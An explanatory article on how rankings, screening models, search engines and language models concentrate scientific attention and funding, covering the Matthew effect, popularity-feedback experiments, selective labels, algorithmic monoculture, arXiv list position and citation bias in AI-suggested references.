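# AI systems that steer attention and money in research and commercialization

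## How attention is allocated, and how the allocation can feed on itself

Attention allocation means deciding which of many candidates a limited number of people will look at. In research, the candidates are papers, grant proposals and inventions. In commercialization, they are start-ups looking for money. Editors, colleagues, programme officers and investors used to do this sorting by themselves, but computer systems now do a growing part of it. Search engines order papers, language models suggest references, screening models remove grant proposals before reviewers see them, and scoring tools direct universities and venture capital firms to the inventions and companies that look most promising.

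Attention was scarce long before AI systems began to steer it. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (Robert K. Merton, 1968) cited a finding that any one chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. In psychology, about half of the research reports in the core journals reached 1% or less of a sample of psychologists within a couple of months, and no report reached more than about 7%. Readers relied on cues to choose what to read, and the author's name accounted for 15% to 23% of the psychologists' choices.

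### Rankings, filters, matches and what they predict

A ranking puts candidates in order, and people read down the list until they run out of time. A filter removes candidates, and nobody sees them again unless someone checks the rejects. A match pairs a candidate with a particular person, such as a paper with a reader who has read similar papers, or a start-up with an investor who has backed similar firms. The three overlap in practice, since few people read to the bottom of a long ranking, so a low rank can amount to a rejection. Screening is any early step that ranks or filters candidates before anyone examines them closely. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish funder, screens grant proposals before peer review.

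Many of these systems learn from past cases. Developers collect old candidates whose outcomes they know and train a model to predict those outcomes from the information available at the start. The outcome they choose, called the training target, might be "was funded", "was cited" or "was cited in a company patent". The model's score for a new candidate estimates how likely that outcome is, so the meaning of a high score depends on the target. A model trained on past funding decisions estimates how closely a proposal resembles the ones that committees liked, but it has no data on whether the research would have worked.

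People who select medical students don't agree on what makes a good doctor, so they have no agreed outcome to predict. They call this the criterion problem. According to *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on machine learning in medical selection, finding a suitable target may be the greatest challenge in building such a model, and a model that leans on academic ability could turn away people with other qualities that medicine needs. Science has the same problem. Citations are a tempting target because they are easy to count, but they take years to arrive and depend on who wrote the paper as well as on its content.

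### The Matthew effect

Merton drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists got too much credit and unknown scientists too little for comparable work, both when they wrote a paper together and when they made the same discovery separately. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. One physicist, when he was unknown, had watched a famous colleague get the credit for something he had also worked out. Later he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

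Merton thought the Matthew effect was unfair to young scientists but sometimes useful to science. A finding by a well-known author gets noticed quickly, and readers with little time have some reason to start with people who have done good work before. The effect does harm when people judge a paper by its author's name instead of its content. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science once turned down a paper that had lost its author's name, then found merit in it after learning that the author was Lord Rayleigh. Merton conceded that next to nothing was known about how often editors and referees did this, so his article establishes that the effect exists but gives little idea of its size.

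Money follows the same pattern, which Merton called cumulative advantage. Research centres with a strong record get more resources and attract better students, who add to the record. Six American universities awarded 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but produced 69% of the PhDs who later won Nobel prizes. Better training and better recruitment could both produce that gap, and the figures do not show how much each contributed.

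### Popularity feedback

Popularity feedback can occur even when no one has a reputation. Being chosen makes a candidate more visible, so people choose it again. Any list sorted by past clicks, downloads or citations has this loop built in. The loop is hard to study in real settings because nobody can check whether a famous paper would have become famous if its first ten readers had opened something else.

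Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran the same market several times. Their website, the Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Its 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a website popular with teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned 20% of visitors to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others went into one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The independent group's downloads gave the researchers a measure of each song's quality, and the eight worlds let them see how differently the same songs could fare with similar audiences.

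They ran two experiments, each with about 700 people per world. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and the eight worlds also showed download counts. In the second, the songs in those eight worlds appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both experiments, inequality was higher in the worlds with counts. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and reported Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when all songs have equal shares to 1 when a single song has everything. The coefficient was 0.35 with counts and 0.25 without in the first experiment, and 0.51 with counts and 0.20 without in the second.

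Success also became harder to predict. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average gap between a song's market share in one world and its share in another. The gap was 0.0127 in the sorted column, compared with 0.004 when people chose independently. With 48 songs, the average share is about 0.021, so a song's share typically differed between worlds by around 60% of the average share. Quality still had some effect. Salganik and colleagues report that the best songs seldom flopped and the worst seldom did very well, while the songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

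The experiment gives strong evidence for its main point, because chance alone decided who saw the counts. It gives weaker evidence about why the sorted column had the stronger effect. The column changed both the layout and the order of the songs, and the participants also differed between the two experiments, with 36% female in the first and 74% in the second.

Krumme and colleagues used the data to work out where the influence acts. They split each choice into two steps, deciding which song to play and then deciding whether to download it. In their model, the chance that a visitor plays a given song is

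v × (αA + D), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the songs,

where v is the visibility of the song's position on the screen, A is the appeal of its title, D is its downloads so far, and α is a constant. A small α means that downloads soon outweigh the appeal of the title. The best fit was 900 for the grid and 200 for the sorted column. Popularity and position changed what people played. They did not change whether people downloaded a song after hearing it. If readers of scientific papers behave the same way, a low place in a list does its damage before anyone has formed an opinion of the paper.

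False popularity can also attract attention. In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers reversed the true popularity ranking of songs in an online music market with 12,207 participants in total. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the reversed ranking did not become real for the market as a whole.

### Two papers in a list

Suppose a search engine orders two papers by past clicks, and the top position draws 1.5 times as many clicks as the second when the papers are equally good. If the paper in second place is 20% better, it gets 1.2 clicks for every 1.5 that go to the paper above it, or 44% of the total. The next time the engine sorts the list, the weaker paper is still on top, and its lead has grown. The better paper overtakes it only if it is more than 1.5 times as good.

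If the better paper had started on top, it would have received 1.8 of every 2.8 clicks, or 64%, and stayed on top. Either order sustains itself, and someone who looked only at the click counts would think readers had decided which paper was better.

### Why a loop need not be harmful

Sorted lists save a lot of time, and popularity usually carries some information about quality. In the Music Lab, better songs got more downloads on average. Krumme and colleagues simulated a longer market, with 100,000 plays instead of about 2,500. Listeners downloaded 51 of every 100 songs they played, up from 39, because the feedback loop had gradually sent them to better songs. Downloads also became concentrated on fewer songs, and the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69.

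A lot depends on what the list sorts by. Raw clicks reflect both quality and position, but an engineer who has measured the advantage of the top place can correct for it. Out of 100 clicks in the two-paper example, the weaker paper, in the top place, gets about 56 and the better one about 44. Dividing 56 by the top place's advantage of 1.5 gives 37, and the ratio of 44 to 37 is about 1.2, the true ratio. Showing the two papers in random order also works, without any prior measurement. Averaged over both orders, the better paper gets about 54% of the clicks. Deliberately giving uncertain or low-placed candidates a turn near the top, in order to learn about them, is called exploration.

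Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, tested a correction of this kind on a simulated Music Lab with 50 songs. One version of the site sorted songs by total downloads. Another estimated each song's quality from the share of plays that led to a download, and chose the order that would produce the most downloads from the next visitor. The second version produced more downloads and often found hits that the first could not reliably find. It also did better when visitors could see the download counts, because the counts were now pushing people toward good songs. But listeners in this model decide whether to download a song as soon as they have heard it, and their downloads reflect their own opinion of it. Scientists take years to judge a paper, and some cite a paper because everyone else does. Dividing citations by readers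 would not correct for that.

Operators of modern recommender systems add to this feedback by regularly retraining them on choices that earlier recommendations influenced. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated two years of this with eight algorithms, retraining each one every month. On data from Amazon shoppers, purchases generally became more concentrated as people followed the recommendations more often. With one algorithm, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed them to 0.95 when everybody did. On music data from Last.fm the change was small, and an algorithm that suggests items similar to a user's earlier choices moved some listening toward less popular artists. Concentration rose more and more slowly in both settings, which suggests that such a loop levels off. Because these are simulations of shopping and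 music, they are better evidence of what can happen to scientific papers than of how large the effect is.

### Selective labels

Someone may still find a paper at the bottom of a ranking, but when a filter removes a candidate, no evidence remains of how good it was. This is the problem of selective labels, in which people observe outcomes only for the candidates that somebody let through. The standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge released that defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) extends the point to other decisions that screen people in or out, and grant funding fits the description well. A rejected proposal produces no results under that grant, so the funder can list the projects that disappointed it but not the good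 proposals it wrongly rejected, which are called false negatives.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. If the model would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but if the model would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment record. A bad loan also costs the lender money and shows up in its accounts, while a wrong refusal harms the applicant and goes unrecorded.

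The uncertainty can be very large. A funder that supported 200 proposals last year might want to know whether a model would have chosen better. If the model also picks 200 proposals, and 120 of them are ones the funder supported, the outcomes of the other 80 are unknown. If 60 of the 120 succeeded, the model's success rate could be anywhere from 30%, if all 80 would have failed, to 70%, if all 80 would have succeeded. Only additional information can narrow that range. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the fact that some human decision-makers are more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would have held, which reveals outcomes that would otherwise be missing. A funder could get the same kind of information by supporting a few low-scored proposals at random.

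Retraining a model on its own accepted cases can make its errors worse. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a single round of such retraining can push a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow. In a loan version of their example, nine applicants in ten belong to one group and one in ten to another, and every one of them would repay. The model starts with a slight preference for the small group and accepts only its members. They all repay, so retraining gives the model the strongest possible preference for them. With data on everybody, retraining would have removed the preference completely. No applicant changed their behaviour, so the shift came entirely from training only on accepted applicants. As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming a range of possible outcomes for rejected applicants and training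 against the worst case in that range. In their lending simulations, this came close to the results of a model with access to every outcome.

### Algorithmic monoculture

A candidate that one funder wrongly rejects can normally try another, but this helps only if the funders make different mistakes. Suppose three funders each miss a good candidate 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same candidate 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), or 27 out of every 1,000 good candidates. If they share one model, all three miss the same 300. Each funder is equally accurate in both cases, so none would notice the difference in its own record. Human reviewers are not fully independent either, since many of them trained in the same departments and read the same journals, so the real figure for three human committees probably lies between 2.7% and 30%.

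Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Different models with the same preferences can have a similar effect, and researchers have measured such overlap among language models that choose citations. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found that a shared algorithm can also harm the decision-makers themselves by lowering the average quality of their choices, even if it is more accurate than each human evaluator it replaces.

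Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a common algorithm. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm always gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have given it a fresh opinion on everyone left. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, but not accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion. Both firms then adopt it and end up worse off on average than if both had used their own evaluators. The proof needs two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be better on average than the one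 ranked second. Choosing after a less accurate competitor must also be better than choosing after a more accurate one.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) set a limit on how bad this can get. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) They proved that firms acting in their own interest always end up with at least half the total value that the best arrangement could give them, however many firms and sources of advice there are. The researchers find this reassuring. Half is a worst case, but a funding system that came anywhere near it would be losing a great deal. The calculation also assumes that a candidate is worth the same to every firm, so it leaves out any benefit from backing different kinds of work. The guarantee depends on each source being more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong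 one. It weakens as that condition fails, and if the condition can fail without limit, the loss can grow without limit. A model that consistently ranks unfamiliar research below familiar research of lower quality would violate the condition.

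## Paper listings and scholarly search rankings

### arXiv's daily list

Many physicists and astronomers find new work through arXiv, a free online repository of research papers. Every weekday it announces the latest papers in each subject by email and on a web page. In the early 2000s, the list gave papers in order of arrival with their full abstracts, so a reader saw about two papers before scrolling. The astrophysics list averaged 30 papers. Each paper kept its position for one day, and neither the search page nor the monthly archive showed that position afterwards.

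In 2008 the astronomer J. P. Dietrich reported that papers at the top of arXiv's daily astrophysics list later received about twice as many citations as papers further down. Visibility could explain this, but so could authors choosing when to submit. arXiv closed each day's list at 16:00 US Eastern time, and papers that arrived just afterwards went to the top of the next one. Authors knew this, and they submitted five times as many astrophysics papers in the ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute period outside the first half hour. If they did this mainly with their best work, those papers would have been cited often anyway.

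Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found a way to separate the two explanations. (Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv.) In August 2008, they looked up the citations of 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004. They classed papers as early if they arrived within ten minutes of the deadline and as not early if they arrived more than 30 minutes after it, leaving out the 643 in between because the authors' intentions were unclear. Some papers that arrived hours after the deadline still came first, either because nobody had submitted early that day or because an administrator had removed the paper above. Their authors had not aimed for the top, so any advantage these papers had was most likely due to visibility.

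The researchers repeated the analysis for two branches of high-energy physics, with a 20-minute cut-off. They compared median citation counts because a few papers with thousands of citations distort an average. The table shows how much higher the median was for papers in first place than for papers lower down.

| Subject | Citations, all first-place papers | Citations, first place by accident | Early downloads, all first-place papers | Early downloads, first place by accident |
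|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +82% | +53% |
| High-energy physics, theory | +50% | +38% | +61% | +44% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | +100% | +71% | +58% | +46% |

The astrophysics figure for accidental first place is imprecise because only 147 papers got there that way. Combining the first three places gives a steadier estimate. Papers that reached them by accident had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for papers in positions 10 to 40. However, a paper often came first by accident because few others were listed that day, so the comparison can't separate the effect of position from the effect of having fewer rivals.

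Haque and Ginsparg suggest that extra downloads in the first days lead to a few early citations, which bring in more readers and more citations. A single day's list would then set off this popularity feedback. They could not trace the process from reader to reader, but the download figures are consistent with it.

A year later, *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) examined papers at the bottom of the list. Just over 80% of web readers in the two high-energy subjects read from the top down, yet papers near the bottom also did well. In phenomenology, papers that came last by accident had a median of 12 citations, the same as those that came first by accident, while papers in the middle had 6. Geography does not seem to explain the dip. Asian papers received fewer citations overall and tended to land mid-list, because 16:00 in New York is the middle of the night in much of Asia, but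 those in the middle did about as well as European and North American papers in the same place.

arXiv could remove these effects by shuffling the list, and some users suggested it. Others objected that the existing order carried useful information, since the early astrophysics papers had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for the rest. Authors were good at judging which of their papers mattered, and a random order would hide that judgment from readers. Haque and Ginsparg preferred to order the list by each reader's interests. Personal lists would still have a top and a bottom, but the same papers would no longer be at the top for everyone.

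The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation, emails new working papers to economists in an order its staff regard as random, which makes the effect of a paper's position easier to isolate. Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, cite a study by Feenberg and colleagues, who found that papers listed first received 33% more views and 27% more citations.

The length of a listing may matter as well as the order of papers in it. Sharma and Desai (2026) examined 37,173 astronomy papers that appeared in six journals between 2020 and 2023. arXiv makes no announcements on Fridays or Saturdays, so papers submitted over the weekend join those from late Friday and Monday morning in a long Monday list. Weekend papers had median citations 12% to 26% lower than weekday papers, a significant difference in five of the six journals. In *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical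 Society*, the largest of the six, the median was 13 for weekend papers and 16 for weekday papers. Perhaps readers tire of the long list, or people who submit at weekends differ from those who don't. Sharma and Desai propose, but have not yet run, a test that compares weekend papers with those submitted late on Friday afternoon. Both groups appear in the Monday list, so its length could not explain why weekend papers did worse.

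### How Google Scholar ranks papers

Google does not publish the ranking formula for Google Scholar, its free search engine for academic work, so researchers have inferred it from search results. They compare each document's position in the default order with its position when the same results are sorted by number of citations. The closer the match, the more weight citations probably have. *Does Google Scholar contain all highly cited documents (1950-2013)?* (2014) describes this method and concludes that citations are the main factor but not the only one. *Can we use Google Scholar to identify highly-cited documents?* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion, citing earlier studies by Beel and Gipp.

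The method shows that the two orders agree, but the reason is less certain. Highly cited papers also tend to have well-known authors and appear in well-known journals, so a formula that favored those authors and journals would produce a similar order. The most cited papers appear near the top either way, so the difference is small for a reader.

Ranking papers by total citations favours older ones. If a 20-year-old paper has gained 5 citations a year and a three-year-old paper has gained 15, the older paper has 100 citations and the newer one has 45. The older paper ranks higher, although authors now cite the newer one three times as often. The higher rank could then bring the older paper more readers and citations, which would help it stay ahead.

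Universities use citation counts to judge people, which also encourages fraud. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues surveyed faculty at the world's ten highest-ranked universities. Most respondents considered citations when evaluating candidates, and over 60% of those who did took the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. The researchers also identified five authors with suspicious profiles. On average, 96% of these authors' citations in their peak year were missing from Scopus, a database that reviews journals before including them, compared with 43% for similar authors. The researchers then posed as a fictional scientist and bought 50 citations from a company. *Scientific Reports* published the study in 2025 as *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*.

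The purchase proves that citations are for sale, but one purchase is little evidence of how many people buy them. According to *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, an article from the scholarly publishers' association ALPSP, more of the businesses that sell fake papers now offer packages of citations too. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest treating a high score on one measure as a warning sign. A scientist's score is the largest *n* for which *n* different papers each cite them at least *n* times. In a separate database, 99% of scientists with at least 100 citations scored 12 or less, while the five suspicious authors all scored 23 or more on Google Scholar. Bought citations could presumably also raise a paper in search results, but the researchers did not test that.

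### Did online search narrow what scientists cite?

Long before AI search, people argued about whether putting journals online had broadened or narrowed what scientists read. Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, combined a database of 34 million articles and their citations with records of which journals were available online between 1998 and 2005. As more issues came online, authors cited newer articles and fewer distinct ones. Each additional year of back issues that a journal put online was associated with an average of 14% fewer distinct articles cited from that journal. Evans argued that searching and following links takes researchers quickly to the prevailing opinion, which may speed up consensus and narrow the range of ideas they build on.

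Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, reported the opposite. They counted citations to 27 million papers and calculated the smallest share of each year's papers that accounted for 80% of the citations in the first two years. A larger share means citations are more spread out. Between 1990 and 2005, the share rose from 24% to 33% in medicine, from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. Only the humanities showed no trend.

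Evans studied how citations changed as journals went online. Larivière and colleagues studied citations across science as a whole and, as they acknowledge, did not include online availability in their data. They concluded that Evans had found either a marginal effect or an artefact, but their data cannot rule out that going online narrowed citation while other changes broadened it by more.

The measure of concentration matters too, especially whether it counts uncited papers. For example, if 50 of a year's 100 papers have two citations each and the rest have none, 40 papers account for 80% of the citations. That is 40% of all papers and 80% of the cited ones. If, in a later year, 10 papers have ten citations each, 80 have one each and 10 have none, it takes 54 papers to account for 80% of the citations. That is 54% of all papers but only 60% of the cited ones. Measured across all papers,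 citations have spread out, but measured across only the cited papers, they have become more concentrated.

Evans measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each paper's share of the citations, so uncited papers add nothing to it. In the example it rises from 0.020 to 0.033, which supports the second observer's conclusion. Larivière and colleagues found that the index had fallen over the century, but it falls whenever the number of papers grows, halving if twice as many papers share the citations in the same proportions. Their 80% measure is therefore better evidence of spreading than their version of the index.

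The starting year can also determine whether citations appear to be concentrating or spreading out. In medicine and the natural sciences, they became more concentrated from the 1960s until about 1990 and then spread out again. A two-year citation window leaves out citations to older papers, which online archives made much easier to find.

Later work supports the finding that citations have spread across more articles over the long term. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, tested how the choice of measure, database growth and other factors affect the trend, and still found that concentration had fallen. The main cause was a drop in the number of uncited articles, which they attribute to the growing importance of Asia and Europe in research. That explanation doesn't involve search engines. Citations are also an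 incomplete measure of reading, since researchers might be looking at more articles while citing fewer, as Open Access News (2008) pointed out in response to Evans.

Researchers also disagreed about the age of cited papers. Evans had found that authors cited newer work as journals went online. In *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2014), the Google Scholar team found that the share of each year's citations going to articles at least ten years old grew substantially between 1990 and 2013. The shares going to articles at least 15 and 20 years old also grew. The team attributed the growth to the ease of finding old articles online. Google had an interest in that explanation, but Martín-Martín, Orduña-Malea and colleagues (2015), in *Reviving the past*, found much the same trend with different data.

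*Back to the past* (2016) gives a less flattering explanation, attributing the trend partly to Google Scholar ranking highly cited documents higher and to readers stopping at the first page of results. None of these studies tested either explanation directly. The trend began before Google Scholar opened in 2004, so Google Scholar's ranking cannot explain all of it. The age of citations also depends on how many new papers there are to cite. Larivière and colleagues note that citation age rose during the two world wars, when scientists published less.

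### Papers recommended on social media

Researchers also rely on other people to choose papers for them. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two popular X accounts, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that post new machine-learning papers, usually within a week of their release. The researchers paired each shared paper with an unshared one from the same venue and year, on a similar topic and by authors with similar records. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their pairs, and those Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, compared with 12. AK also posted 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki shared.

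The two might choose better papers. To check, Weissburg and colleagues compared peer reviewers' scores for the 939 pairs that had them and found no significant difference. They also subtracted any gap in review scores from the gap in citations, reasoning that whatever makes a paper better should affect both. The citation advantage shrank but did not disappear. However, reviewers' scores may not capture how exciting a paper is, and a paper the field was already discussing would attract both the post and the citations.

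Experiments that chose papers at random found much smaller effects. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024), Branch, Côté and colleagues, 11 life scientists with an average of about 15,000 followers each, each tweeted one randomly chosen paper a month. Four other papers, drawn at random from the same journal, served as comparisons. They sent 110 tweets in all. In the five journals with download data, downloads of the tweeted papers were 3.9 times higher than those of the comparison papers on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times higher the next day. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, a journal posted 89 of 177 articles on its own account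 and found no gain in downloads or citations.

With 110 tweeted papers, Branch and colleagues could easily have missed a real gain of 10%, but they would have been unlikely to miss one of about 70%, like AK's. Part of the difference probably comes from the audience, since AK and Komatsuzaki have far more followers than the scientists in the experiment and post in a field where researchers write quickly and follow X closely. The rest may come from the accounts picking papers that would have done well anyway. The arXiv results fit the audience explanation, since nearly everyone who reads an astrophysics list could later cite a paper on it.

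Greenwood and Garg built a feed called Paper Skygest for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders run their own feeds. It shows users posts about papers from the accounts they follow, newest first, and about 1,000 people used it each day in 2025. People were four times as likely to like a post in first place as one that never rose above fifth. The feed sorted posts only by time, so it did not choose the top posts for their appeal. But users may open the feed just after a friend posts, which would exaggerate the effect of position, and Greenwood and Garg say only a randomised trial could settle this.

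### What AI-assisted search changes

Newer search tools match papers by meaning instead of by exact words. *Charting the Future of Scholarly Knowledge with AI* (2025) lists Semantic Scholar, Elicit, ResearchRabbit and Connected Papers among the AI systems for finding literature. In semantic search, a model turns the query and each paper into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the tool returns the papers whose numbers are closest to the query's. An uncited paper can therefore rank first, but if the tool also uses citations to order its closest matches, highly cited papers would again have an advantage.

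Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured what people read after AI search arrived. They used records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, which showed the site each reader came from. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. The researchers compared how reading changed among people arriving from Bing and from Google, which removes any trend that affected both. Bing users opened books 26.3% more often. The median age of the documents they opened fell by 0.18 years, or about two months, and those documents had fewer citations than before.

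They found a similar shift in what authors cite. Compared with similar authors, those whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were 0.38 years newer and had slightly fewer citations.

Both results count against the concern that AI search returns only the classics, but the evidence has limits. The chatbot may have drawn new people to Bing whose reading habits already differed, and signs of AI writing do not show that an author used AI to search. The data end in mid-2024, and the tools have improved much since then. The researchers also measured what kinds of documents people opened, not whether different people opened different ones. If a tool sent every reader to the same little-known paper, the average citation count of the papers they read would fall even as their choices became more alike.

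AI agents can also favor papers that other agents have already picked. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) adapted the Music Lab experiment for 1,000 AI agents, which chose from the 114 regular research articles published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025. Half of the agents could see what earlier agents in their group had picked. Those groups covered 73 papers between them, compared with 90 for the groups that chose independently, partly because each agent who saw earlier picks chose 17% fewer papers. In a second experiment, Chupilkin started randomly chosen papers with five selections, and agents picked those papers 46 percentage points more often.

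## Language models choosing which papers to cite

Researchers can ask a language model to name papers from memory, or they can give it real papers, usually from a search engine, and let it choose which to cite. Models working from memory mostly name famous papers. Models choosing from a list tend to pick the same few papers, even when the list doesn't show which ones are famous.

### References from memory

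Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2024) tested what a model remembers by asking GPT-4 to suggest references for 166 machine-learning papers from four leading conferences. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, they gave GPT-4 each paper's abstract and introduction, with bracketed numbers marking the missing references, and asked for a reference for each number. There were 3,066 references in total. The papers first appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the answers.

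About 64% of GPT-4's suggestions matched a real paper in the database Semantic Scholar. GPT-4 invented the rest or garbled them too badly to identify. It named the paper the authors cited at that exact point only about 7% of the time. Its real suggestions had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the authors' own references.

Some of that gap could have causes other than bias. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and the real papers GPT-4 suggested were older on average. But the gap remained when the researchers compared references from the same period, and when they controlled for title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4 was also more likely to suggest a real paper when the original reference was well known. Comparing each real suggestion only with the reference it replaced narrowed the gap slightly, to 1,257 citations. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same bias,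 although they may have seen the papers in training.

In a much larger follow-up covering every major field, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Algaba, Holst and colleagues sampled 10,000 papers published in leading journals between 1999 and 2021. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked it to suggest as many references as the paper actually had, 274,951 in all. About 43% of its suggestions matched a real publication. Of those, roughly 90% were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were among the top 1%, more than twice the share in the papers' own reference lists.

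GPT-4o recalls famous papers more reliably than obscure ones, so its real suggestions might look famous only because the obscure ones came out wrong. To check this, the researchers compared GPT-4o's real references for each paper with the same number of the most cited references its authors had chosen. GPT-4o's references still had more citations. Whatever the reason, an author who checks the tool's suggestions and deletes the fakes ends up with a list of very well-known papers.

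References in GPT-4o's lists cite one another much as those in human lists do, but the lists consistently differ in content. Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, trained classifiers on the same 10,000 papers to tell the model's lists from the human ones. A classifier that saw only which references cite one another was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One that also had the meaning of the titles was right 93% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a similar pattern.

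Newer models show the same bias toward highly cited papers. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed individual sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to rewrite each sentence with the same number of references. The models' references had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the original ones, and GPT-5.1's had 3.6 times as many.

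Liu and colleagues also had another model sort the sentences by purpose, and its labels agreed moderately well with those of three human annotators. Human authors disputed the cited work or contrasted it with their own in 19% of their citations, while the models did so in only 11% to 17%. Authors cite newer and less famous work when they disagree or compare. The papers they contrasted with their own typically had 322 citations, and those they merely mentioned had 670. A model that writes fewer critical sentences therefore gives little-known work fewer chances to be cited.

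### Choosing ten papers from thirty

A search tool that supplies real papers prevents most fabricated citations, but the model still has to choose among the results. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that choice on its own. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both obscure papers and classics. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, assigned publication years at random, and hid the journals and citation counts.

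Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short pieces, half literature reviews and half position papers. For each piece, the model saw 30 papers drawn at random from a pool of 120 and could cite at most ten. The random draw removed any effect of search ranking, and the papers' invented details removed any effect of prestige. The limit forced the models to choose. In trial runs without it, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable favourites.

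Even if a model had no preferences, chance would spread its citations unevenly. To measure how unevenly, the researchers built a baseline they called the null. For each piece, they picked papers at random from the same panel, with as many citations as the model had made, and repeated this 150 times. With ten citations in each of 120 pieces, the 120 papers averaged ten citations each. An even split would give the top tenth, or twelve papers, 10% of the citations. Under random picking, the twelve most-cited papers got 15.6%.

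| Model | Share of citations going to its 12 most cited papers | Papers it never cited (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.5% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.4% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 |
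| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
| Random choice | 15.6% | 0 |

The twelve most-cited papers received about 30 citations each. A paper appeared in 30 panels on average, so Gemini 2.5 Pro cited these twelve in nearly every panel that included them.

Chance is an even less likely explanation for the papers that were never cited. A model choosing at random would cite a given paper about a third of the time, so the chance of it passing over that paper in 30 panels is (2/3)^30, or about 5 in a million. Some papers appeared in fewer than 30 panels, which raises the average chance to about 3 in 100,000. Even so, with 120 papers, random choice would leave at least one paper uncited in fewer than one run in 200. Every model left at least two uncited, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 20.

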